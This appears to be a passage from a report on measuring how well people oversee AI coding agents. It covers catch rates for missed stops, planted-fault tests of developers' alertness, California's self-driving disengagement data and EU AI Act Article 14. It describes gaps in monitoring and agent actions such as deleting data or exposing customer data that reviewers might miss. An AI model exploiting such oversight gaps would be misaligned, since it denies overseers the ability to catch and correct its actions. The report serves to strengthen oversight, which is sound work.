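This estimate is rough because it depends on only six turns in a sample of 200. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of such turns is about 1.4% to 6.4%. That means between 13 and 59 missed stops among the 920 turns, and a catch rate between roughly 46% and 80%.

The uncertainty matters most when a company compares two periods. If a July review found 12 missed stops in 200 unstopped turns and everything else stayed the same, the estimated catch rate would fall from 64% to 48%, with a range of about 35% to 61%. Chance could easily explain the difference between 6 and 12 missed stops. With four times as many turns at every step, including 800 unstopped turns with 24 missed stops, the range around 64% would narrow to between 55% and 73%. At five minutes a turn, reviewing the unstopped turns would then take about 67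 hours instead of 17.

These ranges account for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers overlook half of the missed stops they read, the true number of missed stops is about 55 and the catch rate is 48%. They may also count too many, because a decision that turned out badly can look like one that obviously needed a human. Reviewers should judge each turn by what the agent or the person could have known at the time, without knowing whether the turn comes from January or July.

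The company should also record whether the agent or a person made each of the 50 justified stops. Suppose the agent made 30 by asking and people made 20 by interrupting. People then caught 20 of the 48 problems that the agent didn't raise, or 42%. If the agent asks more good questions, that share could fall while the overall catch rate holds steady. The company would then be relying more on the agent to ask when it needs a human.

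#### Rare, serious faults

Reviewers can learn very little about serious faults from a random sample of 200 turns. If one unstopped turn in 1,000 exposes customers' data, the sample has an 82% chance of including none of those turns. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 turns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they find none in 200, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 14 of the 920 turns.

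A better use of the same time is to read every turn in which the agent did something risky, such as deleting data, changing who has access or touching a live system. Suppose 50 of the 920 turns qualify. The reviewers read all 50 and a random 150 of the other 870, and find three missed stops in each group. The three in the risky group stand only for themselves, while the three in the random group stand for about 17:

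3 + (3 ÷ 150 × 870) ≈ 20

Treating all 200 turns as one random sample would give 28, which is too high because the reviewers deliberately read more of the risky turns. They still need the random group because a list of risky actions covers only the dangers someone thought of. The list would cover the order page without a login only if someone had included new pages that display customer data.

Reviewers should also score how serious each missed stop was. When Anthropic compared flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode, it had a model score harm from 0 to 10. A reversible action confined to the local workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scored 10. The model separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which is useful because the user may have requested a harmful action. These sessions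 can't be used to estimate an overall catch rate, though, because they include only those that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as suspicious.

### Plant harmless faults

A company can also plant harmless faults, as Anthropic did in its planted-command test, and count how many of them its developers stop. To test people who watch a running agent, a team could have the agent start editing an unrelated file in a disposable copy of the project. The developers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when, and their managers shouldn't see individual results.

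Together with the log, the results can help separate a better agent from less attentive people. In this invented example, reviewers have already judged which interruptions caught real faults:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that people caught | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Real faults that people caught, per 1,000 turns | 30 | 12 |
| Estimated real faults that the agent didn't raise | 30 ÷ 0.60 = 50 | 12 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 27 |
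| Estimated real faults that people missed | 20 | 15 |

The developers became less alert, but fewer faults got past them because the agent improved. The company may reasonably be happy with this, but it has a smaller margin of safety. If a later version of the agent made 50 such faults again, developers who catch 45% would miss about 28, compared with 20 in January.

The calculation assumes that planted faults are as easy to notice as real ones. An edit to an unrelated file is probably easier to spot than a missing login. If so, the company would underestimate how much its developers miss. Planting faults too often would also make people unusually alert. Planting one fault per developer per month would be less disruptive, but a company with 100 developers would then need a month to collect the 100 results in each column.

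### California's self-driving test reports

California collected a similar pair of figures for self-driving cars for more than a decade. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies testing on public roads to report each time a car left autonomous mode because the technology detected a failure or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies had to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each disengagement, and how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode.

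A driver taking the wheel is like an interruption, while a car handing back control is like an agent stopping because it can't continue. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, counted both:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements by the driver | 7,279 | 5,495 |
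| Disengagements by the system | 937 | 1,087 |
| System's share | 11% | 17% |
| Companies reporting | 23 | 18 |
| Apple's share of all reports | 73% | 49% |

The system's share rose by about half. This could reflect a different mix of companies rather than cars getting better at recognizing their limits, because Apple filed nearly three quarters of the reports in 2022 and only half in 2023. The driving also changed, with reports from city streets falling from 3,908 to 1,580 and reports from highways rising from 200 to 1,348.

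Khan and colleagues also note that each company had its own definition of a reportable takeover. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, and left out cases where nothing bad would have followed. This is a sensible way to study the car's safety, but it removes evidence that the driver was paying attention. Other companies had told their drivers to take over whenever they were in doubt, so their counts included many precautionary takeovers.

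The written explanations supplied little of the missing information. Only 3% of the 2022 reports and 5% of the 2023 reports contained a distinct description, because companies reused the same wording. Khan and colleagues also describe an earlier study of the nearly 160,000 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. Its researchers discarded about 147,000 of them, all from two companies that labelled every takeover by a driver "operator takeover". After other exclusions, they analysed the remaining 5,731.

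The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the figures for more than nine million test miles, says the disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies." The reporting requirement also didn't cover cars operating under deployment permits, so a company's disengagements could disappear from the data as it moved from testing to commercial service.

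California has now dropped its requirement that companies report disengagements. The DMV put new rules out for comment in April 2025 and adopted them on April 28, 2026, though some provisions take effect later (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights." Companies must instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, and they no longer have to report precautionary takeovers.

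Companies must also report driverless cars that get stuck and some hard braking. Braking counts if the speed limit is at least 35 miles per hour and the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Hard braking is a much better basis for comparison because a sensor can measure it the same way in every car.

The change makes sense for a regulator that wants to know how reliable the cars are. It is less helpful for judging human control, since a precautionary takeover is often the only sign in the data that a driver was watching. A developer of AI agents would do better to keep publishing data on interruptions and clarification requests, and to add measures of outcomes that don't depend on anyone's decision to step in, such as how often users restore deleted files.

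### What to publish beside the rates

The problems in California suggest what a developer should publish whenever it reports how often people interrupt its agent and how often the agent asks:

- Definitions: which events count as interruptions and clarification requests, when a turn ends, and how often the labels were wrong in a check by hand. Plans, denied prompts and pushback need their own counts.
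- Denominators: the number of turns, sessions and hours of agent work, and how many of those turns ran with nobody present.
- Product settings: the default permission mode, the share of sessions in each mode, any instructions about when to ask, and the dates on which these changed.
- User mix: the share of turns from new and experienced users and from each type of work, with separate rates for each group.
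- Missed-stop estimates: how many unstopped turns reviewers read, how they chose them, how many needed a stop and how serious those were, with a range for the catch rate.

Anthropic's February study already supplies some of this and includes the prompt used to classify human involvement. It doesn't estimate missed stops, which would be the most useful addition.

The developer should also say how missing data could change its results. Baumann and colleagues do this for SWE-chat's success ratings, which average 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that if abandoned sessions deserving a score of zero were missing from the collection and made up 10% of all sessions, the true average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2. The developer could do a similar calculation for the catch rate in a few lines.

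### What the law should require

In its February study, Anthropic argued that it is "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns." For example, it expects that requiring a human to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather have regulators focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions for its users, but most testers in its planted-command test approved a clearly dangerous command, which gives its argument some support. It is harder to tell whether its own products meet the standard it proposes. Auto mode lets people walk away from a long task, which can leave nobody in a position to intervene. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

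Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people responsible for oversight must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies. They must also be able to override its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much, according to the passage quoted by activeMind.legal.

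These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, to those built into products.

The duties also apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Writing software is not one of these uses, so Article 14 would not normally apply to the agent in the shop example. It could apply to an agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments.

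Anthropic's position and Article 14 conflict less than they might seem to. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and the law firm DLA Piper notes that oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule mandates an interaction pattern, but only for a narrow use in which a mistake could lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

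Neither approach specifies what would count as evidence that oversight works. A company's staff could have a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and might still miss most of the agent's faults. DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, which is useful but covers only the problems that someone noticed. To check whether people can intervene effectively, a regulator could ask a company for a catch rate from reviewed turns or the results of a planted-fault test, without prescribing how staff should supervise the agent.
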